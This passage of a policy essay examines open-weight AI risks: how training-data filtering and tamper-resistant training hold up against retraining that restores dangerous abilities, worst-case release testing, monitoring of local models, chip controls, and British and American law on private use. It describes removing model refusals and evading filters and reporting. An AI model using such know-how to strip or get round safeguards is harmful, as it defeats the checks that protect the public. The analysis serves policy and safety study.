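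Moonshot then compared two versions on writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. With three attempts at each task, the version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

The share of cases in which all three attempts failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts hides part of the effect on each one. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. This is a real reduction, but an attacker can make up for it by trying again.

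Filtering training data seems to work less well for hacking than for biology because hacking is so close to ordinary programming. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful assistant, but a model that can repair operating systems has most of the knowledge required to write an exploit. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in its first, longest stage of training.

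Maier points out that the released model is still much better at exploits than Kimi K3. AISI found this version comparable to Mythos 5, even though Moonshot had deliberately weakened it.

Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to push hacking ability beyond what already exists, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models released at least three months earlier. It adds that open models also help defenders, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review. These are reasonable arguments, and few developers publish this kind of comparison. But a closed model available to the public behind a filter gives attackers less help than an open-weight model of equal skill, so waiting three months doesn't make the two releases equivalent.

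### Training against tampering

A developer can also try to make the weights themselves resist later changes. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, the developer repeatedly plays the attacker. It makes a copy of the model, retrains the copy to bring back the dangerous ability, and measures how well that worked. It then adjusts the original so that the next attack will work less well. Roughly, training tries to minimise:

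loss on ordinary tasks + λ × average safety loss after simulated attacks

The first term keeps the model useful. The second is high when an attack has succeeded, and the developer sets its weight with λ. Unlike ordinary safety training, which measures the model's current behavior, this method measures how the model would behave after someone had tampered with it.

On a model with eight billion parameters, one safeguard survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining, while ordinary refusals give way after a few. However, a developer can simulate only some attacks, and a real attacker can choose another. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to the attack could break the defence, and warned that such evaluations easily make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

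Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that it is far too early to give up on such techniques and call for more investment, although they note that other researchers have criticised the techniques for weakening useful abilities and being too easy to get around. Their view seems fair, given that filtering training data withstood roughly ten times more retraining than earlier methods within about a year of this work.

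Even a good safeguard becomes cheaper to break as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a developer wants breaking it to cost at least $10,000 for the next three years. If only chips improve, by a factor of 1.4 a year, breaking it today must cost $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000. If better training methods also cut the work by a factor of three each year, the combined annual factor is 4.2 and the starting cost must be about $740,000. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted a few hundred dollars' worth of computing.

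Nobody will pay more to break a safeguard than it would cost to train a comparable model without one, and that cost is falling too. Only one person has to pay, because whoever succeeds can publish the result, as people already do with models stripped of their safeguards.

Tamper resistance is therefore best seen as a way to delay misuse. A delay can help if others use the time to patch software or tighten controls on materials. Tamper resistance probably delays people with little skill or money for longer than it delays a state.

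### Testing the worst version before release

Because safeguards may not last, a developer can estimate how dangerous a model would be without them. OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests, and it made such an estimate before publishing the model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

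The researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained a version on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web, so it could look up information that had been filtered out of its training data. For hacking, they trained a version on competition problems that require breaking into a system. They then ran both versions through the tests that OpenAI uses for its most capable models.

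Both did worse than o3, OpenAI's leading closed model of that spring, which was itself below the company's High threshold in biology and hacking. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't advance much beyond them. OpenAI expected people to remove the refusals and based its decision to release gpt-oss on a version without them. Hundreds of such versions have appeared since, according to Petropoulos and colleagues.

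The test can miss risks that a stronger attack would reveal. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers, so its result was probably close to the worst that others could do at the time. But the weights stay in circulation while training methods and search tools improve, so a model that was safe to publish in 2025 could become more useful to an attacker later.

Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the release by its own framework, without outside oversight, and against a baseline that keeps changing. Three outside groups of experts did review the method, but OpenAI made the decision. The changing baseline is a harder problem, because if each developer compares its model with the open-weight models already available, every release can look like a small step even though the steps can add up to a large one.

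OpenAI also used a fixed standard, its High threshold, which stays the same whatever competitors publish. By July 2026, all three models in its GPT-5.6 family, even the smallest, had reached High in biology. OpenAI's reasoning for gpt-oss would make it hard to justify publishing the weights of any of them.

One company's strict test doesn't oblige the others to run one. DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting a comparable evaluation. Meta withholds models that it considers a catastrophic risk unless it can reduce the danger enough, according to a person close to the company quoted by the Financial Times. Moonshot's comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro is useful, but it measured what the company had removed from the model, not how much an attacker could put back.

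The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 came closer to an independent check before release. But the institutes tested only the hosted version, as Moonshot had trained it, and published their findings four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. The evaluation did not cover malicious retraining, which anyone with the hardware could try once the weights were out.

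## Whether a private machine can be monitored

When someone runs a model on their own computer, nobody else normally sees their prompts or the model's answers, but several of the programs used to run models do send their makers other information. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes local use as having no logging and no telemetry (automatic reports from a program to its maker), except perhaps where a company runs the open-weight model in the cloud. That description is right about prompts and answers, but not about the telemetry these programs send.

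### What local programs report

LM Studio and Ollama are popular programs that download open-weight models and run them on a home computer. LM Studio (2026) promises in its privacy policy that messages, chat histories and documents never leave the machine when the model runs locally, and Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) contains a similar promise. Jan, a similar program, collects no statistics until the user agrees, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2025). vLLM, which is more common on servers, sends usage statistics by default, and its *Usage Stats Collection* explains how to turn this off.

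| Program | What its maker may receive from a local user | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | Version, operating system and IP address at update checks; model searches and downloads | Not sent |
| Ollama | Version, number of requests, IP address, records of model downloads | Not sent |
| vLLM | Type of processor and graphics chip, cloud provider, model architecture, settings | None in the published example |
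| Jan | With consent, numbers of active and returning users | Not sent |

These are the makers' own descriptions. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) recorded the network traffic of LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp, the engine inside the other two, but reported no findings about that traffic. Ollama and llama.cpp are open source, so outsiders can at least read their code.

The most revealing item in the table is the download record, which could show that someone at a particular internet address downloaded a model with its refusals removed, but not what they did with it. Models altered with one free tool have had 13 million downloads, so almost everyone on a list of downloaders would probably be someone who never planned an attack. LM Studio also says it doesn't tie downloads to individuals and keeps such data only briefly.

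Retraining a model reveals little more. TRL, a Hugging Face library for training models further, sends one anonymous message each time somebody sets up a training run. According to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*, the message includes the library's version, the type of training and the model's architecture. A hospital adapting a model to its records could send the same message as a person training away a model's refusals.

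### Traces on the disk and on the network

Local programs keep records for their users' convenience, and those records can be very complete. Murtuza typed ten prompts into each of the three programs on Windows and Linux, shut the machines down and searched the disks. LM Studio had saved every prompt and answer, with the times and the name of the model. Ollama had saved every prompt typed at its command line but none of the answers. With llama.cpp, Murtuza recovered prompts included in the command that started the program, but none typed afterwards. LM Studio can also keep the text of documents a user has shown the model, even after the user deletes the originals.

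An investigator needs the machine itself, and usually a search warrant, to read these records, and the owner can delete or encrypt them first. The records may help convict someone, but they don't alert anyone before the crime.

A local model that searches the web is easier to observe. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, by Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, examines agents that research a question online. Such an agent visits 70 to 140 domains per request, with distinctive timing. An internet provider or an employer's firewall can see the addresses and the timing, but not the prompt. Using only the addresses and timing, the researchers' system recovered over 73% of what they call the functional and domain knowledge in the prompt, which is roughly what the user wanted and in what field. Visiting a narrower range of sites or disguising the pattern made the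 attack 29% less effective on average.

An internet provider could in theory watch for AI agents that read about pathogens, but it would have to analyse every customer's traffic, and it would also flag many students and doctors. A model kept offline would produce no traffic to analyse.

### Open-weight models on someone else's computer

An open-weight model is much easier to monitor when a hosting firm runs it. LM Studio and Ollama both offer cloud models alongside local ones, and prompts to the cloud models go to a server. LM Studio says everyone who processes these prompts works under zero data retention or equivalent terms. Ollama says it processes them only briefly and doesn't store them afterwards.

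A host that stores nothing can still screen prompts as they arrive. The host decides whether to do so, because the developer who published the weights isn't involved.

Some hosts have given up the ability to read users' requests. DuckDuckGo offers gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B through a host called Tinfoil, which runs them in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't read. DuckDuckGo also removes the user's identity before passing on the request, so Tinfoil can't tell who is asking or what they asked. This protects a patient with an embarrassing question, and it would protect an attacker just as well. A host could run a classifier inside the protected environment to block requests without showing anyone the text, but someone would have to want or require such a classifier.

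People can also rent a bare server and install their own model on it. The company that owns the server knows who pays and how heavily the chips are used, but it doesn't normally look at what the customer's software is doing.

### Filters that come with the operating system

Apple and Google put small language models into their operating systems for jobs such as summarising messages, and both build safety checks around them. When an app sends a prompt to Apple's on-device model, the system screens the prompt and the answer, and returns an error if it flags either as unsafe. On Android, the system service that runs Google's Gemini Nano also manages its safety features. Chrome can also run Gemini Nano on a computer.

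The company that makes the operating system or browser installs and updates these filters. They show that screening can work without a server or a report to anyone, so honest users lose little privacy. However, the filters also block some harmless answers, and users have no trusted-access scheme to apply to. The filters don't cover other models, so the owner can avoid Apple's filter by downloading a different model, which may well be more capable than the one that came with the phone.

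Apple has a comparable feature for pictures, called Communication Safety. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes a reader who says it seems meant to keep children from sending and receiving nudity, while the European scanning plans aim at adults who share images of child abuse. A parent who wants a filter will leave it on, but an AI filter meant to catch the machine's owner has to work against the owner's wishes.

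An operating-system maker could go further and force every model on the machine through its own filter. Apple nearly has that power on iPhones, where it approves most apps before people can install them. On an ordinary PC, the owner can install any program or replace the operating system. Enforcing a filter there would mean selling PCs that run only approved software, as games consoles do. That restriction would affect every programmer, researcher and small software company, most of whom have never run a language model.

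### Reporting built into local programs

A government could instead ask the makers of LM Studio, Ollama and similar programs to add a classifier that reports dangerous prompts. The makers would control the classifier and could update it, and it would cover users who never change their settings.

Anyone else could easily avoid the reporting. A programmer can delete the reporting code from an open-source program and publish the result, as people already publish models without refusals. Older versions would also keep working, as would any version on a computer disconnected from the internet.

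People with something to hide have the strongest reason to switch to programs without the reporter, so false alarms are a bigger problem here than on a provider's server. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, a good classifier flagged about 5,000 harmless ones and nine or ten of the 10 harmful ones. If nine in ten of the harmful exchanges moved to those programs, the classifier would catch about one, and the 5,000 false alarms would remain. Each false alarm would send somebody's private text to a stranger. Murtuza, who wants investigators to be able to use such records, warns that prompt histories can reveal more than a diary.

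Monitoring is much more practical on an employer's computer. The employer decides what is installed, can stop staff from changing it and can tell them about it. Murtuza recommends that program makers offer businesses an optional log of all prompts and answers, with each entry mathematically linked to the one before so that tampering shows. This could expose an employee who uses a local model on stolen documents at work, but not if the employee uses a personal laptop at home.

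### Scanning on the device

Client-side scanning puts the check in the device, instead of in one program that the user can replace. In the best-known attempt, Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would compare photos with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would be able to look at the matching photos and report the user. People could have avoided the scan by not using iCloud for their photos. Apple postponed the plan within weeks, after objections from security researchers and privacy groups, and dropped it in December 2022.

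In 2021, soon after Apple's announcement, a group of cryptography and security researchers published a case against client-side scanning. They argued that it is in practice bulk interception spread across every device, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the privacy community anoni.net. Unlike a traditional wiretap, which needs a suspect, a scanner in the operating system examines everybody. Critics also worry about who controls the list of forbidden content. The list has to be secret, so device owners can't tell whether someone has added political material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection charity, maintains however that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy.

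Even if the charity is right, its argument doesn't apply to requests for weapons. A scanner can detect a known image by matching it against a list of images investigators have already seen. There is no such list of dangerous prompts, since anyone can quickly write a new one. The scanner would need a classifier to assess what each prompt means, which providers find hard even on their own servers, where they can study the errors. If the classifier ran on users' devices, the people it is supposed to stop could also test wordings against it repeatedly without anyone noticing.

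### The European negotiations

The European Union has been arguing about a narrower kind of scanning since 2022, when the European Commission proposed rules against child abuse material that included scanning encrypted messages. The proposal is known as Chat Control. By November 2025 the member states' governments had dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages. By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content, which only the sender and the recipient can read. The German news site netzpolitik.org concludes that client-side scanning should then fall outside the rules too.

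Voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages remained in dispute. Interim rules already allow it, and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that they were renewed in July. For the permanent rules, at least nine governments wanted companies to be allowed to look for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse. The European Parliament wanted searches only for known images. It also insisted that searches target particular users with a judge's permission, as Rudl (2026) reported in late November in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

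Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the plans, says in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists then signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. On December 9, Lekander (2026) reported in *EU’s Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse* that the negotiations had ended without agreement. The interim rules still apply until April 3, 2028.

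None of this would have applied to a local AI model, because the proposal covers child abuse material on online services, and a prompt to a local model isn't a message to anyone. But legislators couldn't agree on how far companies may search even unencrypted messages for evidence of a crime that nearly everyone condemns. That suggests a duty to scan what people type on their own machines, with a classifier that makes more mistakes than image matching, would be much harder to pass.

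### Controls in the chip

Chips are an attractive place for controls because a processor is harder for its owner to change than a program. The US Congress has been considering such controls. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop advanced AI chips from being smuggled to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026, and by July it was expected to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). That bill was still being negotiated in mid-November.

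The mechanisms in the bill are mostly less exotic than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists regular inspections, written confirmation from an American company that it still has its chips, and location checks by "ping". In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is:

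distance in km = 200 × reply time in milliseconds / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

The industry is divided over whether this would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which the chip maker Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) passes on a report that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could do it, though they put nothing in writing. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that inspections at predictable times are weak because a smuggler can move the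 evidence before the inspectors arrive.

The technical dispute hardly matters for private use of AI. The text that Rehman quotes covers chips that go to a foreign country or change hands within one. CBO (2026), the budget office of Congress, adds that the bill would also impose obligations on some companies that can make, sell or transfer advanced AI chips without an export licence. The bill doesn't target graphics cards in American homes. A location check also shows only where a chip is, not what model it is running or what somebody has asked that model.

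Attestation comes closer to monitoring how a machine is used. A chip with this feature can produce a signed statement of which software it has loaded, which others can verify remotely. Some data-centre hardware already has this feature, and services like Tinfoil's depend on it. It is currently used to protect customers, who can check that the host has not added a program to read their prompts.

A limit on use would block certain work on the chip itself. Nvidia tried something like this in 2021, when it sold gaming cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its speed, to leave more cards for gamers. Within about a year, miners had software that removed the limit. Ethereum mining was also easy to detect because it is one distinctive calculation, but an AI model runs the same multiplications whether the request is for a vaccine or a weapon, so a chip can't distinguish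 them.

A chip could, however, combine attestation with a limit by running only models that carry an approved signature. Any change to the weights would invalidate the signature, so a model with its refusals removed wouldn't start. This is only an idea so far. The chip maker or government that issued the signatures would decide which AI models people could run. A hospital that trained a model further on its own records would need permission to use the result, as would a university that modified a model to study how safeguards fail. Chips that people already own would still run models without any check.

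### How much memory a model needs

Chips matter less for small models because almost any recent computer can run one. The main obstacle is memory, since the computer has to hold the model's weights while it works. The space they take up is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

People who run models at home often use a compressed version that stores each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. This compression, called quantization, reduces the model's quality somewhat. A model with eight billion parameters then needs 4 gigabytes (GB).

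| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | What can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | A gaming PC with a 24 GB graphics card |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 35 GB | Two such cards, or a desktop with plenty of shared memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | About 60 GB | An expensive workstation |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | About 500 GB | A data-centre server |
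| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Several ordinary data-centre servers |

The model also needs working memory for the conversation, which can add several gigabytes when the user pastes in long documents. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 18 data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each, or 59 gaming cards with 24 GB each. Most people would have to rent that much hardware.

A computer without enough memory to hold a model can still run it slowly by reading the weights from a disk. For each token, it has to read all the weights that the token uses, which in very large models is usually only a fraction of the total. If a model uses 50 billion weights per token, stored at 4 bits each, the computer has to read 25 GB. This takes about 3.6 seconds on a fast disk that delivers 7 GB a second, so the model produces about 1,000 tokens, or some 750 words, an hour.

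Someone with a single question about a pathogen might tolerate this speed, but an automated attack on a computer network may require the model to write a great many commands and read the results. At this rate, a million tokens would take about six weeks. Hardware limits therefore hinder hacking by AI agents more than they hinder questions about biology.

At present, the open-weight models that are best at hacking need data-centre hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on some simulated networks, is a further-trained Kimi K3 and presumably just as large. Anyone who rents hardware to run it leaves a name or at least a payment record, and a firm that sells access to the model can also screen the prompts. But the Llama 3.3 model that answered the Financial Times' questions about poison, which had been stripped of its safeguards, can run on a powerful desktop computer, and sellers of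 those have no reason to check their customers.

Private machines can also run increasingly capable models. Murtuza notes that modern desktops and laptops can run models as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022. Developers make small models more capable by training them on the answers of large ones, and users can compress models further. llama.cpp supports compression to as little as 1.5 bits per parameter, which would shrink Kimi K3 to 525 GB, though compression that severe is likely to damage the model.

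A model can have at most 40 billion parameters if it is to fit on a 24 GB graphics card with 4 GB left for working memory. Kimi K3 has 70 times as many, so that number would have to halve a little over six times. If the number of parameters needed for the same ability halves every year, a model as capable as Kimi K3 would fit on a gaming PC in about six years, or in about three if it halves every six months. Small models may lag longer in biology, where detailed factual knowledge matters more and a search tool can supply only part of it.

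### Which means would stop whom

| Means | State in December 2026 | Careless user | Determined user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters in built-in models | In use | Stops some requests | Uses another model |
| Reporting by local programs | Technical statistics only | Could catch some, if it covered prompts | Removes it or uses another program |
| Client-side scanning of prompts | No serious proposal; European talks concerned messages | Could catch some | Uses a machine without it |
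| Location checks on chips | Proposed for exported AI chips | No effect | No effect, except on smuggled hardware |
| Chips that run only approved models | An idea | Would stop most altered models | Could stop, once unrestricted chips are scarce |
| Customer checks at data centres | Possible now | Would stop some | Could stop, if the model is too big to run at home and no other host will serve it |

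A scanner could stop some careless users, which is worthwhile. Many criminals are lazy, and a person acting on a violent impulse may not bother to install a second program to avoid it. But the most dangerous users, such as trained scientists and organised hacking groups, are also the least likely to be careless. Scanning everyone else's prompts while missing theirs would not justify the loss of privacy.

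Customer checks at data centres are the most promising of these measures, because they need no access to private machines and affect comparatively few people. They work best on the largest models, which are currently also the best at hacking. The checks will become less useful as smaller models catch up, and a host in a country without such rules could make them much less effective before then.

Chips that accept only approved models are the one measure here that might stop a determined person who uses a small model at home. They would have to be in nearly every new computer in the world, and would take effect only as older computers wore out. A computer bought this year could easily last until the early 2030s, and its owner could keep running any model already downloaded.

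## What the law says about the private user

Criminal law applies to a person alone with a computer, even if nobody is monitoring it. But most crimes involving weapons or hacking begin when somebody gets materials, finds a partner or attacks a computer, and a private conversation with a model usually comes before any of these acts.

Legislators can forbid people from having a tool, having information, preparing an act, or committing it. A ban on tools or information lets the police step in early, but it also covers many people who would never have hurt anyone. Banning only the act spares those people, but the police may then step in too late if the act is the release of a disease.

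| What the ban covers | United States | United Kingdom | Someone with a local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a tool | No general offence for hacking software or AI models | Getting a hacking tool in order to commit a computer crime; AI tools made to generate child abuse images (passed in 2026) | May keep a stripped model in the US; in the UK it depends mostly on intent |
| Having information | No general offence | Information likely to be useful to a terrorist, without a reasonable excuse | A saved answer can be a crime in the UK |
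| Preparing an act | Attempt (intent and a substantial step) or conspiracy (at least two people) | Any preparation for terrorism, with intent; otherwise an attempt | Prompts can help prove intent |
| The act itself | Making or having a biological or chemical weapon; breaking into computers | Much the same | The same crime as without AI |

### American law on weapons and hacking

Under section 175 of the US criminal code, anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. It is a lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years, to have a type or quantity that isn't reasonably justified by research, protection against disease or another peaceful purpose. For that offence, prosecutors don't have to prove a plan to use the agent. A separate statute bans chemical weapons.

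These laws concern materials, so someone who uses a local model to learn how to grow a dangerous bacterium has probably committed none of these crimes if they have no bacterium and have done nothing to get one.

Since 1999 it has also been a crime to teach someone how to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute such information, intending it to help with a violent federal crime. Teaching a particular person while knowing that they plan such a crime is an offence too. This law doesn't apply to someone who asks a local model a question at home, because they aren't teaching anyone. It could apply if they posted the answer in a forum for would-be attackers.

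The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or intentionally damage one by sending it code. Writing malware is not in itself an offence under the Act, which helps security firms that build attack tools to test their clients' systems. People who write malware are usually prosecuted for what they do with it. The British security researcher Marcus Hutchins, for example, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2019 to two charges over banking malware he had written years earlier and a partner had sold to criminals.

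Prosecutors can act before an attack if they can prove an attempt or a conspiracy. An attempt requires the intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it that strongly confirms that intention. Research alone is unlikely to count as such a step, but ordering a toxin under a false name probably would, as would probing a particular hospital's network after writing ransomware for it. The person's questions to a model could then be important evidence of what the order or the probing was for.

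A conspiracy is an agreement between at least two people to commit a crime. Under the general federal statute, one of them must also do something to carry it out, though this can be as ordinary as renting a server. A person who plans an attack only with a chatbot has nobody to conspire with. Federal courts hold that a suspect can't conspire with an undercover agent alone, because the agent only pretends to agree to the crime, and a language model seems even less likely to count as a co-conspirator.

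### Earlier intervention in Britain

Britain also bans biological and chemical weapons and unauthorised access to computers. It differs most in terrorism cases, where the police can intervene much earlier.

The Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to do anything in preparation for an act of terrorism with the intention of committing it or helping someone else commit it. The sentence can be life in prison. Asking a local model for help could count as preparation if prosecutors proved the intention. The Act's definition of terrorism includes serious disruption of an electronic system as well as violence, but the aim must be to influence a government or intimidate the public for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. A ransomware gang that only wants money falls outside the definition. For most other crimes, an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", which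 is closer to the American rule.

Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, even if the person doesn't intend to attack anyone. The maximum sentence is 15 years. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the information must by its nature be likely to give a terrorist practical help, so an ordinary map or timetable isn't enough. Journalism and academic research can be reasonable excuses, but the court held that one defendant, a prisoner who said he had collected such material to provoke his guards, did not have one.

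A saved conversation with a local model could easily fall under section 58. LM Studio stores every prompt and answer, so a user who asks for bomb-making instructions out of curiosity may possess an electronic record of them. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such material over the internet, but that part wouldn't apply to a model running offline.

It is less clear whether a model's weights could count as such a record. A court that followed the 2009 ruling would probably not treat a general model as useful to terrorists by its nature, because it can produce recipes and poems as well as the instructions.

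In Britain, it is also a crime under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 to make, adapt or obtain a program or data while intending to use it for a computer crime. The maximum sentence is two years. Someone who downloads a stripped model to break into a company's network therefore seems to commit an offence as soon as they download it, but a penetration tester who downloads the same file for authorised work does not.

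### What the First Amendment protects at home

Americans have a constitutional defence that people in Britain lack. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Georgia man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film in his home. A state can punish people who sell obscene films, but the court held that it can't tell a man "sitting alone in his own house, what books he may read". In Britain, possessing some kinds of pornography, including images of strangulation, became a crime on November 6, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026).

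In a footnote to *Stanley*, the court accepted that there may be compelling reasons to ban private possession of other kinds of material, and gave the example of a law on defence information that could help someone injure the United States. A government that wanted to ban private possession of instructions for a biological weapon would probably rely on this footnote.

The owner of the instructions would also have an argument under *Stanley*, which protects having obscene material at home even though obscenity has no constitutional protection elsewhere. Technical books about explosives and poisons are ordinarily legal to publish and sell, so it would be odd if a person had less right to read them at home than to watch an obscene film.

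American courts have also considered whether computer code is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government treated such programs as munitions and required an export licence. A district court held in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case, so it never became binding precedent, and the government then relaxed the rules. Other appeals courts have since accepted that code can be speech, but they let the government regulate what the code does when a computer runs it.

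Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than Bernstein's program. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but a file of weights holds billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one and hardly anyone can interpret. The text a model produces may have a better claim, because the user has a right to receive information. Bernstein's argument is therefore most useful against a ban on publishing or keeping a model, and would do little to defend someone who had used one to break into a computer.

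### United States v. Anderegg

A Wisconsin case has tested how far *Stanley* protects what people make with a local model. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and made hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children. They say he also sent such images to a minor on Instagram. The Independent reports that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many depicting abuse.

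The government charged Anderegg with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, sending them to a child under 16, and possessing them. It concedes that none of the images in the charges shows a real child. Anderegg argued that he had a right to make and keep obscene material in his own home. District Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge and left the other three in place.

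The government appealed and lost on August 25, 2026. Judge Lee (2026) wrote the opinion in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* for the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana. The court had to decide how two earlier Supreme Court decisions applied. In 1990 the Supreme Court let states punish people for keeping abuse images of real children at home, because such bans protect the victims and shrink the market. In 2002 it struck down a ban on computer-generated images, since no child had been abused to make them. That ban also covered images that weren't obscene, so Congress passed a narrower one the following year, and prosecutors used it against Anderegg.

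The government gave six reasons why *Stanley* should not protect him. The court's answers are in the full opinion, which LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces:

| The government's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The laptop and the software had travelled in interstate commerce | The films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too |
| *Stanley* covers only obscene images of adults | That ruling depended on the place, the home, and not on what the films showed |
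| Offenders could use the images to groom children | The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2002 |
| The images could make abuse seem normal | The government needs a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to actual abuse |
| A ban would shrink the market for real abuse images | If generated images were a full substitute, few people would risk making real ones |
| Generated images make it harder to prove that other images are real | The government can't ban lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech |

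The judges were uneasy about the result. In a separate opinion, Judge Lee and one colleague asked the Supreme Court for guidance because, since 2002, AI images have become almost impossible to tell from photographs. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The government had until late November to ask the Court to hear the case, unless it got an extension, and doesn't appear to have announced a petition.

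The ruling concerns only the possession charge. Anderegg still faces the other three, including one for production, even though he allegedly made the images on his own laptop at home. The ruling also does not protect people who get obscene images from someone else. Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* describes a case in which another federal appeals court rejected a First Amendment challenge to a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children.

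In a weapons case, the production charge may matter more than the possession charge, because each prompt to a local model produces something new. If the Constitution protects keeping the result but not making it, a user of a local model has much less protection than the owner of a film. The appeals court didn't have to decide that question.

The court's demand for a direct connection to harm is also awkward to apply to weapons. Instructions for a weapon are more obviously useful for an attack than an image is, but a government would have to show that private possession of them leads to attacks, and the evidence on how much models help beginners is mixed. A judge might accept weaker evidence when the possible harm is an epidemic.

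### The British offence for AI image tools

Britain has gone further by making some AI models illegal to own. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a file of model weights qualifies. The maximum sentence is five years.

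Prosecutors don't have to prove that the owner made an image or meant to. The owner has a defence if they can prove that they didn't know what they had and had no reason to suspect it. This matters with AI models because people merge and retrain one another's models, and someone who downloads the result can't tell from the weights what went into it. Other defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence services and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Ministers can also authorise organisations to test such models.

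The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains the reasoning. AI-generated abuse images were already illegal in Britain, but the models that offenders had adapted to make them were not. Offenders trained these models on large collections of abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sold the models to one another. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. In the factsheet, the government promises that the offence won't criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who optimise a model specifically to make abuse images.

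The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on April 29, 2026, but section 72 did not take effect then. The Act leaves the section's start date to ministers, who have been bringing other parts of the Act into force in stages. In late August the official statute site still listed section 72 as not in force, and it is unclear whether that has changed.

The same law extends an existing ban on possessing advice about abusing children to cover guides to making abuse images with AI. Another section deals with tools that create fake intimate images of people. The Home Office published guidance for the police on that offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October.

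### Applying the same test to a general model

Parliament could try to write a similar offence for models "made or adapted for use for" creating malware. How well it worked would depend on the model:

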